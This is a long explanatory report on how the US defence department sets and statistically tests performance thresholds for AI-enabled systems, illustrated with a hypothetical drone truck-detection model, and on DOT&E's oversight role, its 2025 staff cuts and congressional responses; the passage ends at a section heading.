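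A threshold on recall alone fails in the opposite direction. Most detectors give each tile a score and flag those above a cut-off. Engineers often call this cut-off a threshold too, but it is a setting inside the model, separate from the minimum acceptable value in the plan. A developer can raise recall by lowering the cut-off, but this also produces more false alarms. At the extreme, a model that flags every tile has perfect recall and a precision of 1 per cent.

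Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common vehicles are. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the model would have a precision of nearly 99 per cent on a test set where half the tiles contained vehicles, but only about 8 per cent on a quiet evening when ten of the 10,000 tiles did. A precision threshold therefore means little unless the plan also fixes the share of tiles that contain vehicles. The plan must also define what counts as one case, because a truck usually appears in several tiles and the model can miss some of them and still find the truck.

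The mission determines which of these measures needs the threshold. When analysts check every box and patrols must stop the convoy, missing a truck is serious, while a false alarm wastes perhaps ten seconds. The office should therefore set a threshold on recall and a limit on false alarms per hour. The limit matters because checking 189 flagged tiles at ten seconds each would take about half of the analyst's hour. Reducing false alarms to one every ten minutes would require a false-positive rate of about 0.06 per cent, instead of 1 per cent.

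If the commander removed the analyst and sent the model's alerts straight to the patrol, more than half the journeys would be for nothing, and some would end with soldiers stopping civilians. Precision would then need the strict threshold, even though the model had not changed. If planners only wanted to count tiles with traffic, the threshold should apply to the error in the count, because the model would flag 189 tiles where there were 100.

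### Requirements that testers can test

Even a well-chosen measure can lead to a requirement that no one can test. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) asks testers to ensure that a requirement is testable in principle and that a workable test programme could produce the evidence. The second condition is often harder to meet for AI, because a model's output can change sharply after a small change in the input, its behaviour depends on its training data in complicated ways, and its inner workings may be opaque. Testers therefore cannot assume that a good result in one set of conditions will carry over to another.

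"The model shall be robust" fails the first condition because no result would contradict it. "The model shall find 90 per cent of vehicles in all conditions" gives a number, but five types of weather, six of terrain, three light levels and ten kinds of vehicle make 900 combinations. At 200 passes each, testing them all would take 180,000 passes, and the planned field trial has 400. Very high thresholds are also hard to test, even in a single condition, because testers need a great many trials to show with confidence that failures are very rare.

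The office can make the requirement testable by naming the conditions that matter most to the mission, such as trucks on forest tracks at dusk, with and without camouflage nets, and setting a threshold for each. It then has to address the conditions it left out. The National Academies considered it certain that AI models in service will be used in conditions absent from their training data. A second requirement could therefore cover unfamiliar conditions by requiring the system to warn the analyst in at least 95 per cent of cases where fog or a poor link degrades the video beyond a stated level. Testers can check this with a fog machine or by degrading the signal.

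The Department of Defense also wants early tests to inform how units will use the system, which can change the requirement. If the first bench tests showed the model could not reach a useful precision, the office would know to keep the analyst in the loop and could write its thresholds for that arrangement. Revising a threshold for this reason is legitimate if the revision comes before the trial that will use it.

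### The dispute over general benchmarks

A general benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to compare models, such as recognising objects in a large collection of photographs. Its scores are public and easy to obtain and compare, so an office short of time might want its plan to require, for example, a score of at least 90 per cent on a well-known image benchmark.

The case against this is that a threshold depends on a specific mission. The 85 per cent figure has meaning because it refers to particular trucks, at a particular time of day, with a patrol eight minutes away. A benchmark score averages over tasks that someone else chose, with a different mix of objects and different consequences for mistakes. Mission analysis could not show that 90 per cent on ordinary photographs is enough to stop a convoy. Khlaaf and Myers West argue more broadly that claims about AI systems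 rarely specify a precise application. Without one, in their view, nobody can say what level of risk is acceptable, and they hold that general-purpose models in defence should meet the same kind of risk thresholds as other safety-critical systems. Outside AI, the P-8A's range and reliability were strengths in almost any mission, but they could not substitute for a test of whether it could find submarines.

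The best argument for using general benchmarks is that no office can write and test full requirements for every use of a general-purpose model. One model may summarise reports, translate messages and search maintenance records in the same week, and its users will think of new tasks faster than testers can write plans. Abilities also tend to go together. A model that does badly on a broad set of image tasks is unlikely to excel at finding trucks at dusk, so a benchmark can save the office from field-testing 20 candidates. The 2025 guidebook leaves problems specific to generative AI to future editions, and offices that must choose a model before then need some evidence to guide them.

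This reply justifies using benchmarks for screening, but not as the threshold for release, because the consequences of an error differ so much between uses. A benchmark might count a wrong word in a meeting summary the same as a wrong word in a translated surrender offer. The office could reasonably use benchmark scores to cut 20 models to three and then test those three on dusk video.

How far the office can rely on benchmark scores depends on how well they predict results in the field, which it can learn only by running field trials. If the models that scored highest on the benchmark also found the most trucks in several earlier trials, the office could test fewer candidates in the next one.

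## How many tests a threshold needs

Suppose the drone office checked its dusk threshold of 85 per cent with only ten vehicle passes, and the analysts reported nine of the vehicles in time. That score of 90 per cent would be weak evidence that they meet the threshold, because analysts with a long-run rate of only 70 per cent, their rate without the model, would report nine or more about 15 per cent of the time. Analysts with a long-run rate of 90 per cent would report fewer than nine about a quarter of the time.

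More passes would help, but the office also needs a decision rule stating which scores are acceptable. The plan for the field trial requires 175 reported vehicles in 200 passes, although 170 would be 85 per cent. If the rule required only 170, a unit with a long-run rate just below 85 per cent would be accepted about half the time, because luck raises a score as often as it lowers it. If a plan gives a threshold with no sample size or decision rule, people will decide how much luck to allow for after they know the score.

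### Confidence, power and the two errors

Any test can lead the office to accept a bad system or reject a good one. DOT&E calls the chance of accepting a system below the threshold the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a system above it the producer's risk.

Confidence measures the protection against accepting a bad system. A rule gives 80 per cent confidence if a system exactly at the threshold would pass no more than 20 per cent of the time. Power is the chance that a good system passes. It depends on how good the system is, so a plan has to state the performance it assumes. The field trial's rule, that the unit must report at least 175 of 200 vehicles, gives just over 80 per cent confidence. The consumer's risk, which is the chance that a unit exactly at the threshold passes, is about 19 per cent. For a unit that reports 90 per cent of vehicles in the long run, the power is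 about 90 per cent and the producer's risk, which is the chance that it fails, is about 10 per cent.

The chance that a system which passed is good depends partly on which systems developers submit for testing, so it differs from the test's confidence level, though people often confuse the two. If developers submit mostly poor systems, many of those that pass will be poor ones that passed by luck.

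For a fixed number of passes, the office can reduce one risk only by raising the other. To get 95 per cent confidence with 200 passes, it would have to require at least 179 reported vehicles, and a unit whose true reporting rate is 90 per cent would then pass the test only about 65 per cent of the time. Getting both 95 per cent confidence and 90 per cent power would take about 400 dusk passes, twice the planned number.

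In its guidebook, DOT&E set no default for either risk and told programmes to justify their choice from their own circumstances. It also asked for an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance of passing at each level of true performance, so that an official can see both risks before approving the test.

One way to justify the choice is to compare how bad the two mistakes would be. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works through a case where fielding an unsafe AI model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and where the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe before testing. A test with no harmful responses must then raise the odds that the model is safe from even to 100 to 1. If an unsafe model gives harmful responses to 1 per cent of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5 per cent, the test needs 915 prompts.

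### Tests that allow no failures

Suppose the drone office adds a language model that turns an analyst's report into a message for the patrol. A message that names the wrong road junction lets a convoy through, so the users want fewer than 1 per cent of messages to contain this error. The simplest test is to have the model write a set number of messages and accept it only if all are right.

If the failure rate is p, each message is right with probability 1 − p, and n independent messages are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The office wants a model at the limit to pass with a probability of no more than α, the consumer's risk. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and taking logarithms gives:

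n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

The office rounds the answer up to a whole number. For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05, so showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 messages without a failure, and showing one below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. For small p the answer is close to 3/p, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. By the same rule, after n trials without a failure, the office can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

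Looser limits take far fewer tests to check. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for certifying learned control policies, estimates that about 45 clean runs in a robot simulation are enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. The number of runs needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. DOT&E discussed a requirement for a command-and-control system to answer queries with 99.999 per cent accuracy. Showing this with even 80 per cent confidence would take 160,943 correct samples in a row, and the office recommended changing the requirement to one that the programme could afford to test.

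*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) leaves the acceptable failure rate for society to choose, citing aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and calculates the number of trials from that rate. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that testing a program against a limit of one failure in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. It reduces that number by sampling only from inputs for which the program's behaviour is still unproven. That would be hard to do for a language model, because engineers can seldom prove how it will behave over a whole region of inputs.

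A test that allows no failures needs the fewest trials for a given confidence, but it rejects many good systems. A message model with a true failure rate of 0.2 per cent, one-fifth of the limit, would pass the 299-message test only about 55 per cent of the time. The office can improve a good system's chance of passing by running more trials and allowing a failure or two.

| Failures allowed | Messages needed | Chance of passing at a true failure rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.2% |
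|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| One | 473 | 5% | 32% | 76% |
| Two | 628 | 5% | 39% | 87% |

All three tests give the same protection against a model at the limit. Allowing one failure in 473 messages raises the good model's chance of passing to about 76 per cent, but requires 174 more messages. That may be an easy choice when a computer generates the messages, but extra flying hours are expensive. DOT&E's guidebook describes an invented helicopter that must show an average of 17 hours between failures, with 80 per cent confidence, in a trial of 300 flight hours. Even if its true average is 26 hours, it has only a 73 per cent chance of passing.

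Comparing two models can take far more trials than checking one against a limit. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to check a 1 per cent limit on harmful responses, but that detecting a fall from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent with 80 per cent power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model. Running both models on the same questions usually helps, because differences in difficulty then affect both scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a case in which 969 shared questions provide 80 per cent power to detect a three-point gap. The drone office wants to know whether retraining has lowered the detection rate by two points, which would take about 2,180 clips under the same assumptions.

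Testing several candidates also raises the chance of finding a difference where none exists. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods*, comparing four equally good models in pairs without any correction produced at least one false difference 19 per cent of the time, although each comparison had only a 5 per cent error rate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for evaluating language models, corrects for multiple comparisons and calculates the sample size a comparison needs.

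### Why repeated runs are not independent

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. AI evaluations often break this assumption. Suppose the office has 30 written scenarios for the message model and runs each one ten times, because the model's wording varies between runs. If the trials were independent, 300 messages with no failures would be enough to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. But a model that names the right junction once will probably do so again when it reads the same report, so the later runs of each scenario add little information.

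Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the effective sample size is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. With no failures in 55 independent trials, the office could be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate was below about 5.3 per cent.

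More runs of the same scenarios would hardly help. Even with 1,000 runs of each, the effective sample size would stay just below 60. To raise it much, the office would have to write new scenarios, which takes more work than rerunning existing ones. Kaur warns that the effective sample size is only an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which allows the failure rate to differ between scenarios.

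A small correlation between scores on the same item can also matter when there are many runs per item. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect language models' judgements, collected 8,387 scores on 63 items. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but with about 133 scores per item, the full set gave only as much information as about 870 independent scores.

Reports of AI evaluations often leave out the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur examines the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports a test of 328 prompts with five responses to each. Four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produce such a response, but they cannot work out the share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful, which matters more to users. In nine public documents from leading AI developers,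 Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials, and none that described the dependence between trials.

The field trial has the same weakness. Its 200 dusk passes come from eight evenings, with about 25 passes on each, and haze on any evening affects all of that evening's passes. If the correlation between passes on the same evening is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the 200 passes give only as much information as about 59 independent ones. The chance of accepting a unit whose true rate is 85 per cent then rises from 19 per cent to roughly 30 per cent, and the chance of accepting one whose true rate is 90 per cent falls from 90 per cent to about 75 per cent. Sixteen evenings with fewer passes on each would give better evidence.

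Standard corrections for this also work poorly in small trials. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that these corrections need about 50 groups, while the drone trial has eight, one for each evening. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several ways of calculating uncertainty when questions come in groups. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size tested.

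### Factors and levels

A single score can meet the threshold even though the system fails in an important condition. In a designed experiment, testers choose the conditions deliberately and vary several of them together. The drone team might choose three factors with two levels each: light (day or dusk), terrain (open ground or woodland) and clutter (few or many objects that resemble vehicles, such as sheds and wrecked cars). This gives eight combinations, and 400 passes allow 50 for each. Suppose the analysts report these numbers of vehicles:

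| Vehicles reported out of 50 | Open ground, little clutter | Open ground, heavy clutter | Woodland, little clutter | Woodland, heavy clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 49 | 49 | 48 | 47 |
| Dusk | 49 | 48 | 48 | 31 |

The dusk total is 176 out of 200, which passes the test. But in cluttered woodland at dusk the analysts reported only 62 per cent of vehicles, fewer than the 70 per cent they manage without the model, and the enemy in this example moves trucks along forest tracks at dusk. Clutter, woodland and dusk each have little effect alone, so the drop comes from their combination, which is called an interaction. Testers who started from open ground by day and changed one factor at a time would have missed it.

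Testing every combination is also efficient, because each pass contributes to the comparison for every factor. The team compares 200 day passes with 200 dusk passes, then uses the same 400 passes to compare the two terrains and the two levels of clutter. If detection fell from 95 per cent by day to 85 per cent at dusk, and the passes were independent, the team would have a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting the fall. For the same fall between two of the eight combinations, with 50 passes each, the chance is under 40 per cent, so the results in the table are clear only because the failure is so large.

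DOT&E (2013) argued in a July memorandum that testers should calculate power this way, for detecting differences between conditions. A single power figure for the whole trial depends only on the number of passes, so it would be the same if the team flew all 400 over open ground at noon. A month earlier, DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) had criticised the Navy's operational testers for designing trials only to verify thresholds. The drone office needs both calculations, one for the threshold in the release decision and the other to show the commander where the system works.

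A full design, which tests every combination of factors, needs many more trials as the number of factors grows. A howitzer example in DOT&E's guidebook has six factors, including projectile, range and time of day, which make 192 combinations. The testers plan 96 missions, chosen so that they can still estimate the effect of each factor and the interactions they consider most likely. But a test has to be large enough for the measure that needs the most trials, which here is reliability. Checking it takes 160 missions, so the testers use the extra 64 for special cases such as emergency firing and crews in protective suits.

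### Stopping rules written in advance

A fixed sample can waste trials when the answer is clear early, so testers may want to look at the results as they arrive. This is safe only if the plan allows for it. Suppose the message model makes one error in its 299 messages. The office then switches to the test that allows one failure in 473, runs another 174 messages, and accepts the model if it gets them all right. This gives the model two chances to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass about 7.6 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

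The office could write a two-stage rule in advance that keeps the risk at 5 per cent. It would run 350 messages and accept the model if there were no failures. If there was exactly one failure, it would run another 164 messages and accept the model only if it got them all right. A model with a failure rate of 0.2 per cent would pass about 75 per cent of the time, almost as often as in the 473-message test, and testing it would take fewer than 410 messages on average.

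Other rules let testers check the results after every trial. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed one for kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. The developer sets a limit on the probability that the next output will contain a new kind of failure, and an error rate for the whole procedure. After each trial, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on that probability, and the developer can stop testing once the bound falls below the limit. The guarantee covers all the checks together, so frequent checking does not weaken it. On records of real coding-agent sessions, the algorithm gave tighter bounds than a standard estimator corrected for repeated checks.

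This rule covers only new kinds of failure. A message model that often named the wrong junction could satisfy it once testers had seen the problem, so the office would still need its 1 per cent test. The plan should also define the categories of failure before testing starts, because a team that uses a few broad categories will run out of new ones sooner.

Bayesian designs need fewer new trials because they count earlier evidence. Testers first write down a prior, a range of plausible failure rates with a probability for each, and update it with the new results. Suppose the developer has already run 1,000 messages without a failure on simpler reports, and the testers count each one as a tenth of a trial. Starting from a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, they would need 198 new messages without a failure, about 100 fewer than without the developer's results. If they counted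 each old message as three-tenths of a trial, they would need no new messages. Because the weight can decide the result, the testers have to agree on it before the trial.

DOT&E's guidebook required a plan with a Bayesian design to state where the prior data came from and how the analysis would use them. It also warned against priors so strong that new results could hardly change them. In one of its examples, technicians had already run about 5,500 tests on a mobile laboratory's detectors. The testers gave these results less weight in planning the operational trial because soldiers would run the equipment.

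In another of the guidebook's examples, a reliability test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles by the classical method but only 2,940 by the Bayesian one, with the same consumer's risk. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) reports on work to combine contractor, developmental, live-fire, simulation and operational data in this way, so that testers can evaluate weapons faster.

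### Test cases that do not represent use

A larger sample measures performance under the test conditions more precisely, but it cannot correct for differences between those conditions and the field. Kaur gives the extreme case of a model that fails only on a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but very common in the field. Such a model could pass a huge test and then fail most of the time in the field.

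Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts in the sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the sets represent deliberate attacks.

Testers can correct for some differences between a trial and real use if they know how often each condition occurs. The drone team gave each combination 50 passes to compare them, but enemy convoys will not be spread so evenly. If 80 per cent of the dusk convoys drove through cluttered woodland and the rest were divided equally among the other three conditions, analysts would report about 69 per cent of the trucks, not the 88 per cent in the trial. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes building a statistical model of the conditions in use, drawing test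 cases from it at random and fixing both error rates in advance. This method depends on the model being right, and existing test cases often do not follow the same distribution.

Reweighting cannot help with a condition that nobody has tested. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the performance of black-box AI components is unknown in untested scenarios. Snow would still be untested after another 2,000 passes in the drone team's summer trial. The two proposed January flights might add just 50 passes, but they would be the office's only field evidence about winter.

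## Who approves the plan, who may change it and who enforces it

By autumn the office may be over budget and units may be asking for the model, which would make it tempting to cut the drone team's two January flights. If the programme manager could cut them without asking anyone, the plan would only be a record of what the office once intended to do. The plan is a commitment because other people have to approve it and any later changes, and the programme cannot hold its operational tests until they do.

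### Approval before testing

The approver depends on whether the programme is on the Pentagon's oversight list. If it is, the Department of Defense requires the programme to share drafts with DOT&E and submit the final plan at least 30 calendar days before the decision it informs. The programme, the testers and DOT&E can agree on a different timetable, but no operational or live-fire testing can start until DOT&E approves the plan and its projected funding.

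A programme that is not on the list has the same deadline and also needs approval before testing, but it submits its plan to the decision authority that will later rule on the system. That official has good reason to want reliable evidence, because a failure in the field would reflect badly on the decision. But the official also has a schedule to keep, and could approve a small trial to get an early answer without any independent office having to agree that the trial is large enough.

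The under secretary for research and engineering approves the developmental part of the plan for the largest programmes under developmental oversight, and only advises for the others.

The Department of Defense expects an update to the plan after any major change to the programme, such as a change in funding or capability, in addition to a new approval for each later acquisition decision. It does not specify how large a funding cut must be to count as major, so the manager and the approver could disagree about whether losing two flights qualifies.

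### The independence of the testers

Approval by DOT&E means more than approval by the decision authority because the law separates the office from the people who buy weapons. Under the statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints a civilian director with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. The President can remove the director but must tell Congress why. The director can take concerns directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's permission, see any test record in the department and send observers to any operational test.

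A related statute rules out some easier ways to get a favourable result. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the director decides how many units a major programme must buy for testing, so the manager cannot save money by providing a single aircraft. Computer simulations alone do not count as operational testing. Contractors who helped develop a system generally cannot advise on its testing without a written waiver.

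These powers cover the test more than the decision that follows it. DOT&E can refuse to approve a weak plan and delay the test. The law, published in Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, requires major programmes to hold an initial operational test before full production, but it does not require the system to pass. If the Pentagon decides to use the system sooner, the director must report on it as soon as possible.

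### When a system misses its threshold

Suppose the analysts in the dusk trial report 166 of the 200 vehicles, or 83 per cent, when the plan requires 175. Most of the vehicles they missed were in cluttered woodland. For major equipment, the decision authority considers the operational results together with live-fire results and early manufacturing experience before deciding whether to start full production. The official responsible for the drone model would also have to use judgement rather than rely on the trial result alone, and would have four main options.

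The office could have the developer fix the model and then repeat the trial, which makes sense if the engineers know the cause and the units can wait. The new version would need 200 passes of its own, and the office should count the attempts. A unit with a true rate of exactly 85 per cent has about a 19 per cent chance of passing one trial by luck, but about a 47 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. An official who saw only the third result would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

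The authority could instead restrict the model to daylight and open ground. Units would get a useful model early, but they would still have trouble stopping convoys on forest tracks at dusk. The restriction would work only if analysts knew about it and commanders followed it under pressure.

A third option is to change the requirement, which the manager cannot do alone. The users would have to agree that a lower rate was enough for the mission.

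Finally, the authority could field the model as it is and record the shortfall. If patrols stop every truck that analysts report in time, an average of 3.4 trucks from a convoy of 20 would get through, which is more than the limit of three but fewer than the six that would get through without the model. A commander who expects convoys this week could reasonably choose the model, as long as the patrols know its real performance and someone remains responsible for improving it. The Navy made a similar choice with the P-8A, and DOT&E kept monitoring the aircraft's submarine search.

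An automatic ban on fielding after a missed threshold would be harder for an impatient official to get around, but it would also keep the drone model from units whose current method is worse. Congress sometimes considers a stricter consequence for a particular system. The House's fiscal 2026 defence bill, as listed by Congress.wiki, had a section limiting purchases of the KC-46 refuelling aircraft until someone certified that its deficiencies had been corrected.

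### Justified revisions and lowered bars

Suppose the office wants to lower the dusk threshold from 85 to 80 per cent. With 200 passes and the same 80 per cent confidence, the number of vehicles needed to meet the threshold would fall from 175 to 166, the number the analysts scored. Nobody could tell from the new threshold alone whether the change was justified.

Lowering the threshold would be justified if intelligence staff found in April that convoys had shrunk from 20 trucks to 15. The enemy still needs more than three trucks to get through, so the patrols would have to stop 12 of the 15, or 80 per cent. The users would change the requirement, the team would update the plan and the approver would sign it in May, a month before the trial. The change would not be justified if the analysts scored 166 in June and the manager then circulated a memo in July calling 80 per cent "operationally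 adequate".

Real cases can be less clear, because new information sometimes arrives after a trial. If the convoy estimate changed in July, 80 per cent might still be the right threshold. The office would then need to explain where the new estimate came from and show that it had used the same calculation as before. It should also be able to say that it would have raised the threshold if the convoys had grown. The decision authority should see that the analysts missed the original threshold and met the revised one.

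To judge a threshold change later, a reader would need the old and new thresholds, the reason for the change and its source, the approver's name, and the dates on which the office changed the threshold and first saw the results. Department of Defense rules require part of this record. Each plan must state whether it is new, an addendum or an update, and if the team keeps the plan in digital form, it must have a system that traces changes and shows them to the main people involved.

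Since 2002, DOT&E has also had to assess, in its annual report to Congress, any waivers of or deviations from the requirements in test and evaluation master plans, including the concerns they raise and what officials are doing about them. This should expose a programme that skips its January flights without permission, but it may miss a lowered threshold. If the users first change the requirement and the approver then signs an updated plan, the programme has not deviated from its plan.

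### The cuts of May 2025

DOT&E can control revisions only if it has enough people to read the plans and understand the systems. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons testing office, cut personnel* reported that the order also ended the office's supply of contractor staff, and that Hegseth estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

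The office previously had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Even if the order had removed 96 people, saving $300 million would mean saving more than $3 million per person, so most of the savings would have to come from contractors and other spending.

GAO's June 2026 audit of the reorganisation breaks down the cuts by area and shows how far the office had recovered by January 2026. The breakdown starts from 89 civilian posts rather than 126.

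| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had held between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years. Some programmes left for reasons such as cancellation, a merger or the end of testing, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. By January 2026 the list was about 35 per cent shorter, but the office had about 49 per cent fewer posts. Any programme that left the list while still in development would now send plan updates to its own decision authority.

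Action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in areas they did not know well. Scanlon reported particular gaps in electronic warfare. The end of a support contract cut off access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee. The action officers thought all this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

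The order also removed the office's senior deputy directors, whose civil service grade was roughly equal to a two-star general's rank. Less senior action officers took over their duties. When DOT&E objects to a plan, its representative may now be junior to the officials who want the plan approved.

Oversight of the middle-tier pathway was already limited. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of these programmes, but Scanlon reported that only 15 of about 110 were on its oversight list by February 2026. The decision authority approves the test plans for the other 95 or so. Action officers worried that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire testing.

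Much of this evidence comes from people whose own office lost staff, and they had an obvious interest in describing the damage. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undetected faults, but no confirmed case. With fewer people looking for such faults, cases would be harder to find, so the lack of one a year after the order is only weakly reassuring.

### Duplication and speed

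The Pentagon argued that the cuts would remove duplication and get weapons to troops faster. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told reporters that the order returned the office to its statutory role and showed greater trust in the services, DefenseScoop reported.

DOT&E duplicates some work, since it analyses data that a service's test agency has already reported on. But Congress wanted that second look because its members distrusted the services' own reports. GAO found that DOT&E had become less able to oversee the 173 programmes that remained on its list, which suggests that the order removed more than unnecessary work. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which gives the Pentagon's case some support.

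The argument about speed is harder to test. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Scanlon, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is serious because troops who wait years for better equipment are in danger too. But to make that trade sensibly, an official has to know roughly how well the equipment works. In the drone example, somebody measured both options, so the commander can choose a model that finds 83 per cent of trucks over a method that finds 70 per cent.

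GAO's findings on the reorganisation do not show whether programmes now move faster. Its 2026 assessment of weapon programmes found that the Pentagon was still struggling to deliver technologies quickly and that some of the costliest programmes were delaying milestones. Major programmes take years, so this is weak evidence about the effect of an order issued only a year earlier. The cuts could slow some programmes, since fewer staff may take longer to approve test plans. A former senior defence official also warned DefenseScoop about delays. GAO had earlier recommended involving testers sooner and testing more iteratively, which is another way to gain speed.

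The internal review that Hegseth cited might help settle the question, but the order did not identify who conducted it. In an August 2026 letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Donald Norcross and other members of Congress wrote that, as of May, the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. They asked who had calculated the $300 million in savings and how.

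### The end of public test reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links on its website to 25 years of annual reports. The Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group, reported that the Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал reported in *Пентагон закрив доступ до звітів про випробування зброї* that readers now needed a special access card and that the Pentagon feared adversaries would use AI to exploit the reports.

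That fear has some basis. Each report is unclassified, but a model could search all of them for weaknesses that recur across many weapons. However, POGO found on 17 August that anyone with the addresses could still open the files on the Pentagon's website, so removing the links had given little protection by then. POGO has since published links to the reports.

The law requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report, with no controls on distribution. POGO cites a separate law on making such reports public and argues that the removal appears to break federal law. Terrill reported at the end of August that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. Congress can still read about waivers and missed thresholds if DOT&E keeps sending its reports. But outsiders learned of the P-8A's poor submarine search from the public reports, and without them they would find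 it much harder to check the Pentagon's account of a future aircraft.

### The AI oversight office

The Department of Defense makes its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer responsible for guidance on writing testable requirements for AI-enabled systems and on testing those systems. In the drone case, this guidance should help the team write the dusk requirement, but the officer would not approve the plan.

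GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined how the Pentagon carries out its responsible AI policy, which is meant to ensure that AI systems are safe and trustworthy. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts that month.

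The services and agencies carry out the policy themselves, and the central office provides guidance and training, so the Pentagon does not expect three people to examine 378 systems closely. The staff shortage is therefore more likely to make guidance late or thin than to leave systems unexamined. This would most affect a programme office that has never bought a model, because it would have to work out its AI requirements with little help.

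In August 2025 the Pentagon's AI officer began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. GAO recommended that the AI officer address staffing needs and define the roles and meeting frequency for the forum where officials discuss responsible AI. A new AI strategy in January 2026 put more weight on speed, which makes it harder for a small office to keep its guidance up to date.

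### Action by Congress

Congress responded to the cuts at DOT&E through the defence act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The act requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also authorises the director to make agreements with federally funded research centres for help with test planning and data analysis, and requires the secretary to fund those agreements.

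Another provision gives the director access to the armed forces' approved test and evaluation master plans for independent review. PolicyRisk's text of the law does not limit this access to programmes on the oversight list, so DOT&E could use it to examine plans that decision authorities have approved. But it would see them only after approval, when they are harder to change. The same act requires operational testing to support the objectives of the wider acquisition system, and officials who want to move faster could cite this requirement when DOT&E asks for a longer trial.

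Congress also asked DOT&E to report on the effects of the reorganisation within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act passing. Scanlon found that the office had not submitted that report by May 2026. By June the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes and whether the director has enough authority over staffing.

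According to Bill Sponsor (2026), the House defence bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on DOT&E's deputy directors, and the Senate committee's bill has one on an alternative pathway for test and evaluation. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, but an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed. On 18 September, POGO reported that the two chambers were about to begin negotiating a final text.

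## What the plan must add for systems that learn from data and keep changing

The officials who sign the drone office's plan agree to test one particular model. If the developer retrains it in October, units receive a different model, and the results from the 200 dusk passes flown in June are for a version that nobody uses any more. Conventional programmes have this problem occasionally, when they fit a new engine or radar, but a programme built around a learned model may have it every few weeks.

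### Why learned behaviour is harder to test

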